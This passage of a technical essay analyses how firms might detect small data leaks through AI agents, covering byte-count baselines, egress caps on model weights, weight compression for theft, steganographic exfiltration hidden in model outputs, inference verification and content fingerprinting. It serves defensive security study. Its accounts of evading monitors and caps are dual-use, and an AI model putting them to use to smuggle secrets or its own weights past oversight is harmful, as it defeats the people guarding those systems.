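In Eng's example, someone releases four patient records. The highest-scoring record belongs to a man with HIV, and its weights add up to 2.5, which is capped at 1. He is one of two male lawyers in Edmonton in the full table, so his record scores 1/2 = 0.5. With x = 1, the M-score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With x = 10 it is 0.57, and for very large x it approaches 0.5.

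The choice of x strongly affects how the M-score rates selective leaks. Eng describes a release of ten records in which one scores 1 and the other nine score 0.0001 each. With x = 1, the M-score is 10. If a thief took only the one serious record, the M-score would be 1, a tenth as much for practically the same harm. A very large x removes this difference, but then a thousand serious records score about the same as a single serious record.

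Vavilis and colleagues found another fault in the M-score, which is that only the worst record counts. They compared two leaks of four patient records each, both with one HIV patient. In the first leak, the other patients had flu or migraine and took common painkillers. In the second, two of the others had swine flu, and the medicines were more revealing. Both leaks had an M-score of 2. Their own measure, L-Severity, adds up the scores of all the records, and gave the first leak 1.15 and the second 2.10.

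Security experts then rated the severity of ten simulated hospital leaks as low, medium or high. L-Severity's ratings matched theirs fully on seven leaks and partly on two. It rated the remaining leak medium because few records had leaked, while the experts rated it high because the information was so sensitive. One case is weak evidence, but it is the kind of leak a selective thief would cause.

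Most of what the office agent handles is text, which has no columns to weight. In *TM-Score*, Vartanian and Shabtai (2014) extended the idea to documents and emails and tested it on Enron's emails. Their score rises as an insider gradually sees more sensitive material.

### Worth it to whom?

Someone has to supply the weights for all these scores. *Eliciting domain expert misuseability conceptions* (2011), a follow-up to the M-score, compared asking experts to score records directly with asking them which of two records was more sensitive. A field study favoured the second method, but comparing every pair among 100 items takes 4,950 judgments, and among the firm's 100,000 documents it would take about five billion. Vavilis and colleagues reduce the work by letting an item inherit the sensitivity of its category, so paracetamol gets the general score for medication unless an expert sets another.

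The harder problem is that the firm's experts know what the data is worth to the firm, but a thief may value it quite differently. A facilities manager would probably give a low weight to an email ending the cleaning contract at Leeds in March, but a supplier who has heard rumours of a sale could infer from it when the sale might happen.

Vavilis and colleagues deal with some of these connections by linking items. In their example, a patient who takes a certain antiviral drug has a 90% chance of having HIV, so they give the drug 90% of the diagnosis's sensitivity. This works for connections an expert has already thought of. Alvim and colleagues point out that medical researchers keep finding new links between diet and disease, so a person's favourite dish may be harmless today and sensitive in a few years.

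The value of a message also depends on what the recipient already knows. If the supplier had learned earlier that the board's minimum was either £30 or £35 million, the best offer would already have been £35 million, and the agent's "yes" would have been worth nothing. The firm can't see what the recipient already knows, so it can't tell whether the email is worth millions or nothing.

A defender can avoid these judgments by assuming the worst possible thief. The measure that Issa and colleagues propose, maximal leakage, does this. Wu and colleagues give its formula as

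log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the probability that the system sends message y when the secret is x. The formula contains no gain function, so nobody has to know what the secret is worth. But a k-bit message has 2^k possible values, each contributing at most 1 to the sum, and an agent that can write anything about what it has read may reach the full k bits. The worst case for a 40 KB summary is then 320,000 bits, whether it contains the board's minimum price or the opening hours of the warehouse. The defender is back to counting bytes, unless there is some way to show that the message doesn't depend on the secret at all.

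## Can the alarm threshold be lowered far enough?

If a limit of 24 MB a day is too high to catch ten pages of notes, a firm that can only count bytes can lower it. But false alarms then increase quickly, because leaks are so rare among ordinary transfers.

### One leak in a million transfers

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes the problem of false alarms in systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low, as in the earlier example of 1,000 senders and one thief. Forgetting this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

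The same arithmetic gives the precision of an alarm:

precision = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of transfers that are leaks, d is the share of leaks the monitor detects, and f is its false-positive rate.

Suppose the engineering firm's staff and software make 1,000,000 outgoing transfers a day, and one of them is a leak. A monitor that detects 90% of leaks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. On a day when it catches the leak, the security team has to find the one real alarm among about 1,001. The monitor's average precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 0.09%. One leak a day is a pessimistic assumption. If the firm has one a year, the monitor produces about 365,000 false alarms in that year.

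Detecting more leaks would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every one would have a precision of 0.10%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 0.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one in a million harmless transfers.

Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day. It has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries. Even if the detector never misses an intrusion, a third of its alarms are false when the false-alarm rate is one in 100,000, and about 98% are false when the rate is one in 1,000.

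He doubted that anyone would keep responding to such alarms. Studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Nobody had run such studies in computer security, so this was an informed guess. A firm could now have a language model check the alarms first, but the model would have to read the messages, so the monitoring would no longer rely on volume alone.

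### Lowering the limit step by step

How many false alarms a given limit produces depends on the sizes of ordinary transfers. Assume, purely for illustration, that they follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. Let the median be 40 KB and the standard deviation 0.8 in base-10 logarithms, so that about two-thirds of transfers are between 6 KB and 250 KB. With a limit of T on any single transfer, the expected number of false alarms a day is

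1,000,000 × [1 − Φ((log₁₀ T − log₁₀ 40 KB) / 0.8)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The last column of the table assumes that one person can check 50 alarms a day, at about ten minutes each.

| Limit | Leak of that size | False alarms a day | People needed to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | The whole archive | Practically none | None |
| 52 MB | About a thousandth of the archive | 50 | 1 |
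| 10 MB | The 20 documents about the Leeds plant | 1,360 | 27 |
| 30 KB | Notes on those documents | 562,000 | About 11,200 |

On these assumptions, a threshold of 150 MB, Palo Alto Networks' default for investigating large uploads, would cause about four false alarms a day.

The 10 MB row depends heavily on how much sizes vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, a 10 MB limit would give less than one false alarm a day, and the firm could reasonably use it. With 1.0, it would give more than 8,000 a day. The archive row probably understates false alarms, because real networks carry backups and other huge transfers that would be almost impossible under a lognormal distribution.

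The result for the notes hardly depends on the assumptions. The notes are smaller than the median transfer, so any limit low enough to catch them also sets off an alarm for more than half of the firm's transfers. With a standard deviation of 0.5, false alarms would rise slightly, to about 599,000 a day.

### Subtracting what the monitor can predict

A cleverer approach is to count only the bytes that could carry new information. Borders and Prakash did this for web browsing in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008). They noticed that most of what a browser sends either repeats what it sent before or follows predictably from what it has received. For example, it sends its version number and preferred language with every request, and when it loads a page, it requests the images and scripts that the page lists.

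Their monitor therefore records the pages each computer has received and predicts the requests that should follow. It compares each actual request with the nearest prediction and counts the edit distance, the size of the list of changes needed to turn one into the other. When a user clicks one of n links on a page, the requested address may be hundreds of characters long, but the choice conveys only log₂ n bits.

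Borders's patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (2009), describes a fuller version. It runs the scripts on each page to find the links they create, and it also counts the information that someone could convey through the timing of requests. A click on one of 64 links then counts as 14 bits, or less than two bytes, if the previous request was less than three seconds ago: 6 bits for the link, 2 for the type of link and 6 for the timing. If the timing assumptions hold, the total is an upper bound on the leak, however the sender has disguised the data.

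Borders tested the method on 30 days of browsing by ten co-workers, friends and relatives, a total of 507,505 requests and 475 MB. The average request shrank from 980 bytes to 15.8, a reduction of about 98.5%, while gzip compression only reduced it to 132 bytes. Borders also inserted a 100 KB leak, in short bursts, into a day of browsing. The leak was barely visible in the raw byte count but stood out after the subtraction. He estimated that a thief who could once have hidden a leak in a week's traffic would have to spread it over a year.

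These figures imply that each volunteer sent about 1.6 MB a day before the subtraction and 27 KB after it. Ten pages of notes, about 30 KB, would have added 2% to the first figure and more than doubled the second. For people browsing the web, the subtraction makes it possible to detect a leak of that size by counting bytes.

The number of false alarms a firm would get is harder to estimate, because Borders left the choice of threshold to later research and requests varied widely around the average. Requests that matched a known link usually came to a few bytes, but many of the others came to a few hundred. The method also has to read the requests, so it can't measure fully encrypted traffic. Borders suggested sending all such traffic through a gateway that decrypts it, or installing software on every computer to hand over the encryption keys.

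The office agent presents a more basic problem, because it sends email. Borders and Prakash chose web traffic partly because its format fixes much of each request, whereas most of an email is free text. Borders also left the text of webmail messages out of his data to protect the volunteers' privacy. When the agent answers a supplier's question, nearly every sentence is new, so a monitor can't predict it from earlier traffic. Compression would shrink honest answers, but it would shrink a leak by about as much.

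### A baseline for each agent

A limit on single transfers is the same for every sender. A separate baseline for each sender, like the one behind the office agent's limit of 24 MB a day, reflects that sender's habits and leads to far fewer checks. If the firm had 1,000 senders whose daily totals followed bell curves, limits set three standard deviations above their averages would cause only one or two false alarms a day. Real totals have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so there would be more false alarms, but probably still a manageable number.

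How small a leak such a limit can catch depends on how steady the sender is. On an average day, a leak of size L crosses the limit only if

L > kσ

With k = 3, catching a 30 KB leak requires a standard deviation below 10 KB. The office agent's standard deviation is 4 MB, 400 times that limit.

An agent with a narrower job could send steady enough traffic for a low threshold to work. Suppose the firm runs a second agent that emails one delivery form to a haulier every evening. The form averages 20 KB, with a standard deviation of 1 KB, so the limit is 23 KB. An extra 30 KB of notes would set off the alarm immediately, but a one-word answer added to the form would not trigger it.

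Axelsson mentions another weakness of learned baselines, which is that an attacker can train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. If an employee has used the agent to pass on confidential files since the week the firm installed it, those messages are part of the baseline.

The firm also has to know which traffic belongs to which agent. The office agent has its own machine, but many agents run on an employee's laptop with the employee's permissions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a network monitor can detect an encrypted connection but can't identify the program that opened it, and that unrelated services often share the same delivery network. They wrote a detector that runs on the laptop. In a small test with 12 artificial agents, it found every agent in most runs. But when a provider used a shared delivery network, the detector could identify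 a connection only for the one to five minutes that the laptop kept a record of the provider's name. In only about one scan in three did it detect an agent that worked intermittently.

### Adding up the weeks

Monitors can also total a sender's traffic over a longer period, as Microsoft's 30-day check does. This helps because good and bad days partly cancel out. If the days vary independently, the average total over n days is nμ but the standard deviation is only σ√n, so the limit becomes

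T_n = nμ + kσ√n

For the office agent, with σ = 4 MB and k = 3, the room below the limit is as follows.

| Period | Room for a single leak | Room for a steady leak, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 MB | 12 MB |
| 30 days | 66 MB | 2.2 MB |
| 365 days | 229 MB | 0.6 MB |

With limits set over longer periods, a patient thief who wants the whole 50 GB archive needs much longer to take it. Removing it through this agent would take about 11 years under the daily limit, 63 years under the monthly one and more than two centuries under the yearly one.

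A monthly total, however, allows a larger single leak than a daily limit does, so a firm that adopts one should keep its daily limit too. Neither limit would stop the notes. Even a new set every day for a year would total 11 MB, well within the yearly allowance of 229 MB.

The table also makes the method look better than it is. A big project can raise an agent's traffic for weeks, so high and low days no longer cancel out and the total varies more than the formula predicts. A yearly baseline would need several years of records, and few agents have done the same job for that long.

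*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. For example, a firm might wait to see whether the same sender triggers more alarms before investigating. That could work well against an employee who leaks something every week, if each leak is big enough to trigger an alarm.

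### What agents normally send

The 12 MB a day assumed for the office agent covers only its email. If an outside company hosts the agent's model, the agent also sends that company the text of whatever it reads, often many times over.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains why, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent sends the model a request, the model asks for an action such as opening a file, and the agent performs it and sends back the result. At the time, Codex included the whole conversation so far in each new request, partly so that OpenAI would not have to store customers' data between requests. If the first request has s bytes and each step adds a bytes, then n requests send

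ns + a × n(n − 1) / 2

bytes in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task that takes twice as many steps can send almost four times as much data.

The best direct measurements of this traffic come from work on mobile network standards. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports on 200 tasks that a personal-assistant agent carried out under various network conditions. The instruction for each task averaged 144 bytes, but the agent sent an average of 176 KB over the internet to carry it out, including its standing instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. It contacted 28 different destinations across all the tasks. At 176 KB per task, an agent that handled 200 tasks a day would send about 35 MB, nearly three times the office agent's email.

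Coding agents appear to send much more. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. In the median step, the model received about 119,000 tokens that it had already processed and 875 new ones. Bouazizi found that chat requests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per token. At that rate, one median step would send between 0.5 and 0.65 MB if the software resends everything without compression. About 20 steps would match a day of the office agent's email.

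The number of steps also varies widely. Tool results prompted 15 steps in the median session, but more than 1,100 in 1% of sessions. A baseline built on such sessions would have a very large standard deviation, so kσ would be large too.

Some of the surges come from harmless product features. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a developer who reports a problem can choose to send Anthropic a copy of the project's conversations from the past seven days, including code. The balance between uploads and downloads isn't a steadier measure. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) notes that it can change within a session, for instance when a user switches from text to images or video.

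The baseline can also move when the agent's job stays the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three programs for running coding agents. With the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, each step added a median of 648 tokens to the next request under one program and 937 under another. Switching the model to DeepSeek-V4-Flash under the second program raised the median to 1,308. An ordinary software update could therefore raise an agent's traffic by 40% or more.

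A change in how the agent connects can have a far bigger effect. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how fixing one bug can take dozens of requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI now offers a persistent connection for this kind of work, and its documentation, *WebSocket mode*, tells developers to send only the new material at each step, with a reference to the previous response. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex has moved most of its traffic to this mode. For the median step in the TraceLab data, the change would cut the amount sent from more than 500 KB to about 4 or 5 KB. For weeks afterward, a monitor with a 30-day baseline would apply a limit about a hundred times too high.

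So agents make the baseline noisier if the firm counts all their traffic together. The size of this effect is uncertain because Bouazizi gives averages and the TraceLab figures describe sessions, while a daily limit depends on how much traffic varies from day to day. Most of the extra traffic goes to a few known companies, so a monitor can count it separately. The office agent's email would then keep its old baseline of 12 MB a day, with all its limitations. Canale and Soulis warn that agents can also reach models through resellers and relays with unfamiliar names, so the firm would have to control which routes its agents may use.

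Another option is to run the model on the firm's own computers, which keeps this traffic off the internet. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes one developer who switched from Claude to a GLM model running inside the company. The share of code changes that repaired earlier mistakes rose from 46% to 75%. A study of one developer can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the new software around it, but a firm should expect that keeping the work in-house may mean somewhat lower quality.

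If the firm keeps using an outside provider, Borders's method would work better on the traffic to that provider than it does on email. In the same study, the provider had recently processed 99.3% of the text sent to Claude, so a gateway that could decrypt the requests could subtract nearly all of it. But much of what remained would be the contents of files the agent had just opened. An agent that reads the board's plans sends them to the provider, and the byte count is the same whether it reads them for a legitimate task or for a thief.

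## When does counting bytes still work?

A limit on outgoing bytes protects an asset when a thief needs most of its bytes to get most of its value. It doesn't protect the board's minimum price for the Leeds plant, which two bits were enough to reveal. The best example of an asset it does protect is the weights of a large AI model, the billions of numbers that make the model work. A thief with all the weights can run the model anywhere, free of the developer's monitoring, but half of them are worth very little.

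Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the data centre that holds them lets out no more than 1 GB a day. A complete copy would then take at least 1,000 days to leave, even if the thief controlled every computer inside. The ten pages of notes on the Leeds plant, at 30 KB, would use 0.003% of one day's limit.

More generally, let S be the size of the smallest copy worth having, c the daily cap, and D the number of days before somebody stops the theft or the asset loses its value. The cap protects the asset if

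S / c > D

For weights, D is limited because models become outdated. A thief who began copying a model in early 2024 under this cap would be finishing about now, long after the model went out of date.

A hard cap also avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't have to distinguish leaks from legitimate traffic, so it also blocks legitimate traffic that exceeds the cap.

Payment card records are an intermediate case. Each record is worth something by itself, so a cap reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. If a record takes 100 bytes, the office agent could send 120,000 of them a day within its spare 12 MB.

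### What the laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic has written the most about limits of this kind. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights. These were among more than 100 security controls the company introduced for its more capable models. The security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic.

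In the longer report that accompanied the announcement, Anthropic called this control experimental, while many of the others followed established practice. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Setting the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to work out what data was leaving and how. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

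The limits came first in a list of ten notable controls that Anthropic published in February 2026, in a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic claimed only that they make the removal of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It did not claim it could stop states that use novel attacks, or insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report, the limits were still on the list in August, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Neither the 2025 report nor the February one gives the size of the cap, so outsiders can't do the division themselves.

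OpenAI has put more emphasis on access. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires encryption, separate network segments and strict access controls for its more capable models, but specifies no cap on outgoing data. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, continuous monitoring and multi-party approval as protections for unreleased weights. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds sandboxed environments with restricted egress. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had redrawn its network boundaries so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. These measures restrict who can open a connection and may well be worth more than a cap, but they don't limit how much a thief can send once a connection is open.

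### Smaller copies and larger allowances

The figure of 1,000 days assumes the thief has to send the full terabyte, which is probably too optimistic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that a thief can compress the model before sending it. Developers compress models too, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can accept a copy that works poorly at first and repair it later with some extra training.

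The team compressed a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter. After the extra training, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They call this a 16-fold reduction, but it is closer to 14-fold compared with the usual 16 bits per parameter. They also suggest larger models could shrink 100-fold or more. The evidence for that is weaker because it is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on how well a restored model performs.

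Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a cap of 1 GB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights takes 1,000 days, so if p is 1%, the theft has about a 0.004% chance of succeeding.

| Reduction in size | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
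| 16-fold | 63 | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 90% |

To get back to 1,000 days after a 16-fold reduction, the defender would have to lower the cap to about 60 MB a day. Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress, but preferred a low-overhead forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps an owner trace a stolen copy but doesn't prevent the theft.

The cap must also cover every place that holds a copy. Claude's weights sit in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay. If 50 sites each allowed 1 GB a day, a thief with access to all of them could take a different fiftieth from each and have the full terabyte in 20 days. Backups are a further problem, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs to take only the key,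 which is typically 16 or 32 bytes long.

Legitimate traffic is harder to cap because it grows with the number of users. If each user of a chatbot receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 KB, a daily cap of 1 GB is enough for about 33,000 users. Ten million users need 300 GB a day, and a thief who could use all of that could take the terabyte in less than four days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) suggests compressing the honest text as one remedy, because text generally shrinks more than weights do. Language models can compress ordinary text to roughly a tenth of its size. The ten million users would then need 30 GB a day, and the theft would take about a month, which is better but still uncomfortably short.

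### Recomputing the answers

Another remedy is to check seemingly legitimate traffic for hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who has taken over the server that runs the model. The thief uses steganography to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to users. The answers read naturally and have normal lengths, so a byte count would show nothing unusual.

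The scheme works because a language model's answers are less random than they look. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws a random number to pick one. Suppose "price" has a probability of 60%, "cost" 30% and "fee" 10%. The software might pick "price" if the random number is below 0.6, "cost" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "fee" if higher. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who has the model, the conversation and the seed can work out which token should have come next.

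The provider logs every conversation along with its seed. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample of them. The server already has each complete answer, so it can check all the tokens in one pass, which takes much less computing time than generating the answer did.

The results don't match perfectly because computers round numbers and a busy server may add them in a different order, which shifts the probabilities slightly. If the random number was 0.3, an honest server would have sent "price", and "cost" would be a strong sign of tampering. If it was 0.5999, an honest server could have sent either word. For each token, the checker estimates how likely an honest server was to send it with that seed and flags the token if the likelihood is below a chosen threshold.

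A thief who wants to avoid flags can use only the tokens that pass. If A_t is the set of tokens that would pass at position t, the whole answer can hide at most

Σ_t log₂ |A_t|

bits. A position where only one token passes hides nothing, and a position where two pass hides one bit. Without the check, each token could carry about 16 bits.

The team tested this on four open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. Their likelihood estimate wrongly gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, so they added a check on whether the token was among the model's top choices. With a cut-off of eight choices, a token that fails the likelihood test but passes the new check can carry at most 3 bits.

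For the largest model, the scheme reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount. At that rate, stealing 1 TB of weights would take over 200 days if it previously took one. Compressing the weights to one-sixteenth of their size would shorten this to about 13 days. However, these figures assume that the thief can use every answer the service sends, and most thieves would receive only a small part of them.

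The false-positive rate is uncertain, because the paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. For 500-token answers, a rate of 1% would produce about five false flags per answer, and a rate of 0.01% about one in every 20 answers. Either way, one flagged token is poor evidence of theft, so a security team would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues let each provider decide how to add up the flags. They calculate that if 1% of answers hide something, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers.

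The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The thief must not control the checking server, alter the logs, predict which answers the server will check or influence the seeds. A thief who could try many seeds might find one for which the honest answer happened to carry the right message. There must also be no other way out, such as the timing of the answers or a developer's laptop. The experiments covered only ordinary token-by-token generation. Many services now speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts the text, and the checker might need changes to support it.

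The scheme has a more basic limitation for the engineering firm. It detects tampering with the server, but the office agent can leak a secret without any tampering. If an employee asks it to mention the board's minimum price in an email, the model writes the price itself. The trusted server, given the same request and seed, would produce the same email and let it through. Even a tampered server could still leak a secret this small. A 500-token answer could carry about 8,000 bits unchecked, and the 0.5% left with checking is 40 bits, more than enough for a price.

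### Answers from a fixed list

A defender can go further and stop the agent from writing freely at all. Suppose the office agent may answer a supplier only by choosing one of eight standard replies. Each choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 50 answers carry at most

50 × log₂ 8 = 150 bits

or about 19 bytes. The next table shows how many answers various secrets would need, if the agent and the recipient had agreed on a code.

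| Secret | Bits | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the board would accept £35 million | 1 | 1 |
| The day of the sale, within a known year | 8.5 | 3 |
| Which one of the 100,000 documents matters most | 16.6 | 6 |
| A random 128-bit key | 128 | 43 |
| A random 256-bit key | 256 | 86 |
| Which 20 of the 100,000 documents matter | 271 | 91 |
| Ten pages of notes | 240,000 | 80,000 |

Only the first four fit into 50 answers. The longer key is safe even if all 150 bits describe it, because the remaining 106 bits are far too many to guess. The notes are safe too, because even compressed to a tenth of their size they would take 8,000 answers, or 160 days at 50 a day. But the k-bit bound gives little protection to a secret with few plausible values, and most of what the supplier wants to know about Leeds is that kind of secret.

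The allowance has to cover the whole period during which the secret must be kept. An agent that sends 50 answers every day can leak a 256-bit key in two days. The defender also has to hold every other feature of the message constant. If the agent can choose the minute of the hour at which it replies, each answer carries another 5.9 bits. Fifty answers then carry about 445 bits, enough for the list of 20 documents. Replies should therefore go out at set times, in the order of the questions, and without a comment box.

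A few bits can also be more useful to a recipient who already knows most of the answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this with two of Anthropic's models. A small model, Haiku, tried to solve problems in mathematics, science and programming, then asked the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. With Opus's answers, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, depending on the test.

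Most of that came from Haiku checking its own work, rather than from the ten bits. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered between 6.5% and 67%. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered. The ten bits made a clearer difference on some of the harder tests, particularly when Opus also wrote the questions. In one programming test with Opus writing the questions, Haiku recovered 52% of the problems, compared with 36% working alone.

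The same experiment suggests a way to build a safer service. The most capable model, whose weights most need protection, would send out only yes-or-no answers, and a smaller model outside the strict cap would use them to write the full text. Alternatively, the smaller model could write N drafts and the larger one could pick the best, sending out log₂ N bits. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues didn't test whether yes-or-no answers would help with summaries or advice, which have no single correct answer.

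The engineering firm could use fixed replies for routine questions, such as whether an order has arrived or an invoice is due. The agent that fills in the haulier's delivery form might need only these. But suppliers also ask about drawings, tolerances and faults, which no list of eight replies can cover. For those, the firm would have to either have an authorised person approve the release of particular information, which is called declassification, or let the agent write freely again.

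## Does inspecting outgoing content catch small leaks?

If the office agent has to write freely, the firm can still inspect each message before it leaves. Unlike counting bytes, inspecting content can raise an alarm over a tiny leak. A rule for card numbers, for example, flags a single number in an email of any length. But secret information is harder to recognise when the sender can put it in any words.

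Two of the five main methods for inspecting outgoing content rely on hashes. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, so a monitor can look for a secret without keeping a readable copy of it.

| Method | What the system stores | What it compares | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Formats and keywords | Each string in the message with each format | A match, or a set number of matches |
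| Registered records | Hashes of real database entries, such as account numbers | Hashes of the values in the message | An exact match, often of two fields from one record |
| Fingerprints | Hashes of word sequences from confidential documents | Hashes of the message's word sequences | Enough shared hashes |
| Trained classifier | A statistical model learned from labelled examples | The message with what the model has learned | A score above a threshold |
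| Language-model judge | A written policy | The message, and sometimes its recipient and purpose, with the policy | A verdict that the message breaks the policy |

### Patterns and registered records

Pattern matching works well on card numbers because they have a known length and contain a check digit. The standard test, called the Luhn check, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten. Nine out of ten random numbers fail this test, which prevents many false alarms.

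The board's minimum price for the Leeds plant has no such format. A pattern for pound signs followed by numbers would flag it, but also every quotation and invoice the office agent sends. The firm could add the sale's code name as a keyword, but as Sabir and colleagues point out, a rule that looks for a project's name misses any message that discusses the project without naming it.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested this limit on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. Patterns, together with a rule that matched the name of each document's known subject, found 800 of them. The 100 they missed were all names of references, such as "Greta Fontaine", which were not on record and had no distinctive format for a pattern to match. Three designs that added a trained model found all 900, but needed a list of exceptions to avoid masking business terms such as "pallet jack".

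Registering records works well for the names and numbers a firm already holds. If the engineering firm registers its customer database, the monitor can detect a customer's surname next to the same customer's account number. Requiring both fields prevents false alarms from emails that only mention a common surname such as Smith. Registering "£35 million" would help much less, because the same figure may appear in harmless emails and the agent could reveal the price without writing it.

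### Fingerprinting a sentence

Fingerprinting extends exact matching to ordinary prose. Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, called it the most natural choice for detecting data leaks and said that leading commercial products commonly used it. Its arithmetic comes from web search, where Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, set out a way to find nearly identical pages and tested it on more than 30 million of them.

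The program first strips out punctuation and capital letters. Then it cuts the text into overlapping sequences of w words, which Broder calls shingles, and hashes each one. With w = 3, the sentence "The board will sell the Leeds plant for £35 million" has ten words and gives eight shingles:

- the board will
- board will sell
- will sell the
- sell the leeds
- the leeds plant
- leeds plant for
- plant for £35
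- for £35 million

The program compares two texts using the Jaccard index, the same measure used for agreement between document reviewers. Here the index is the number of shingles the texts share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts combined. Broder calls this the resemblance. The table compares the board's sentence with four sentences that the agent might send.

| Outgoing sentence | Shared shingles | Different shingles in total | Resemblance |
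|---|---|---|---|
| The board will sell the Leeds plant for £35 million | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| The board will sell the Leeds factory for £35 million | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| £35 million would be enough for the board to part with the Leeds plant | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| The lift at the Leeds plant is out of order | 1 | 15 | 0.07 |

Changing one word affects up to w shingles, so replacing "plant" with "factory" removes three matches. The ordinary paraphrase in the third row reveals the same secret but keeps only one match. It scores lower than the harmless sentence about the lift, so any threshold that flags the paraphrase will also flag the harmless sentence.

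Small size, on the other hand, is no obstacle. If the agent pastes the board's sentence into a 500-word email, the resemblance between the sentence and the whole email is only 8/498, or 1.6%. Broder therefore defines a second score, containment, which divides the shared shingles by those in the first text alone. If S(A) is the set of shingles in text A, the containment of A in B is

c(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

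The copied sentence has 100% containment in the email, but a monitor doesn't know in advance which sentence someone will copy. It can count matches instead. Shapira and colleagues describe a system that looks up the outgoing document's hashes in a database and reports any confidential document that shares more than a set number of them. If that number is five, one copied sentence is enough to trigger a report.

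This works only if the database contains those hashes. The firm's 100,000 documents, at about 1,500 words each, would give about 150 million shingles, which would take up about 750 MB with 40-bit hashes, the length Broder used. Many systems save space by keeping only a sample of the hashes, which is enough to recognise whole documents. But if a system keeps one hash in ten, there is a 43% chance that it has none of the eight from the board's sentence, and it would almost never have more than five. All the hashes for the 20 documents about Leeds would take up only about 150 KB, so the firm has little reason to sample them.

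Fingerprints also cause false alarms. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, an invitation to play poker matches a confidential email about a pilot project because the same man signed both with his full contact details. Their improved method discards word sequences that also appear in harmless documents. It also lets a sequence skip some words and sorts the rest alphabetically, so that a synonym or a change of word order is less likely to prevent a match.

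This helps catch lightly edited text. But even when the method allows up to two skipped words, the paraphrase about Leeds shares only one three-word combination with the original, and it would probably discard that combination because "the Leeds plant" is common in the firm's ordinary mail. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in language models, also warns that measures of word overlap often miss paraphrased and inferred content.

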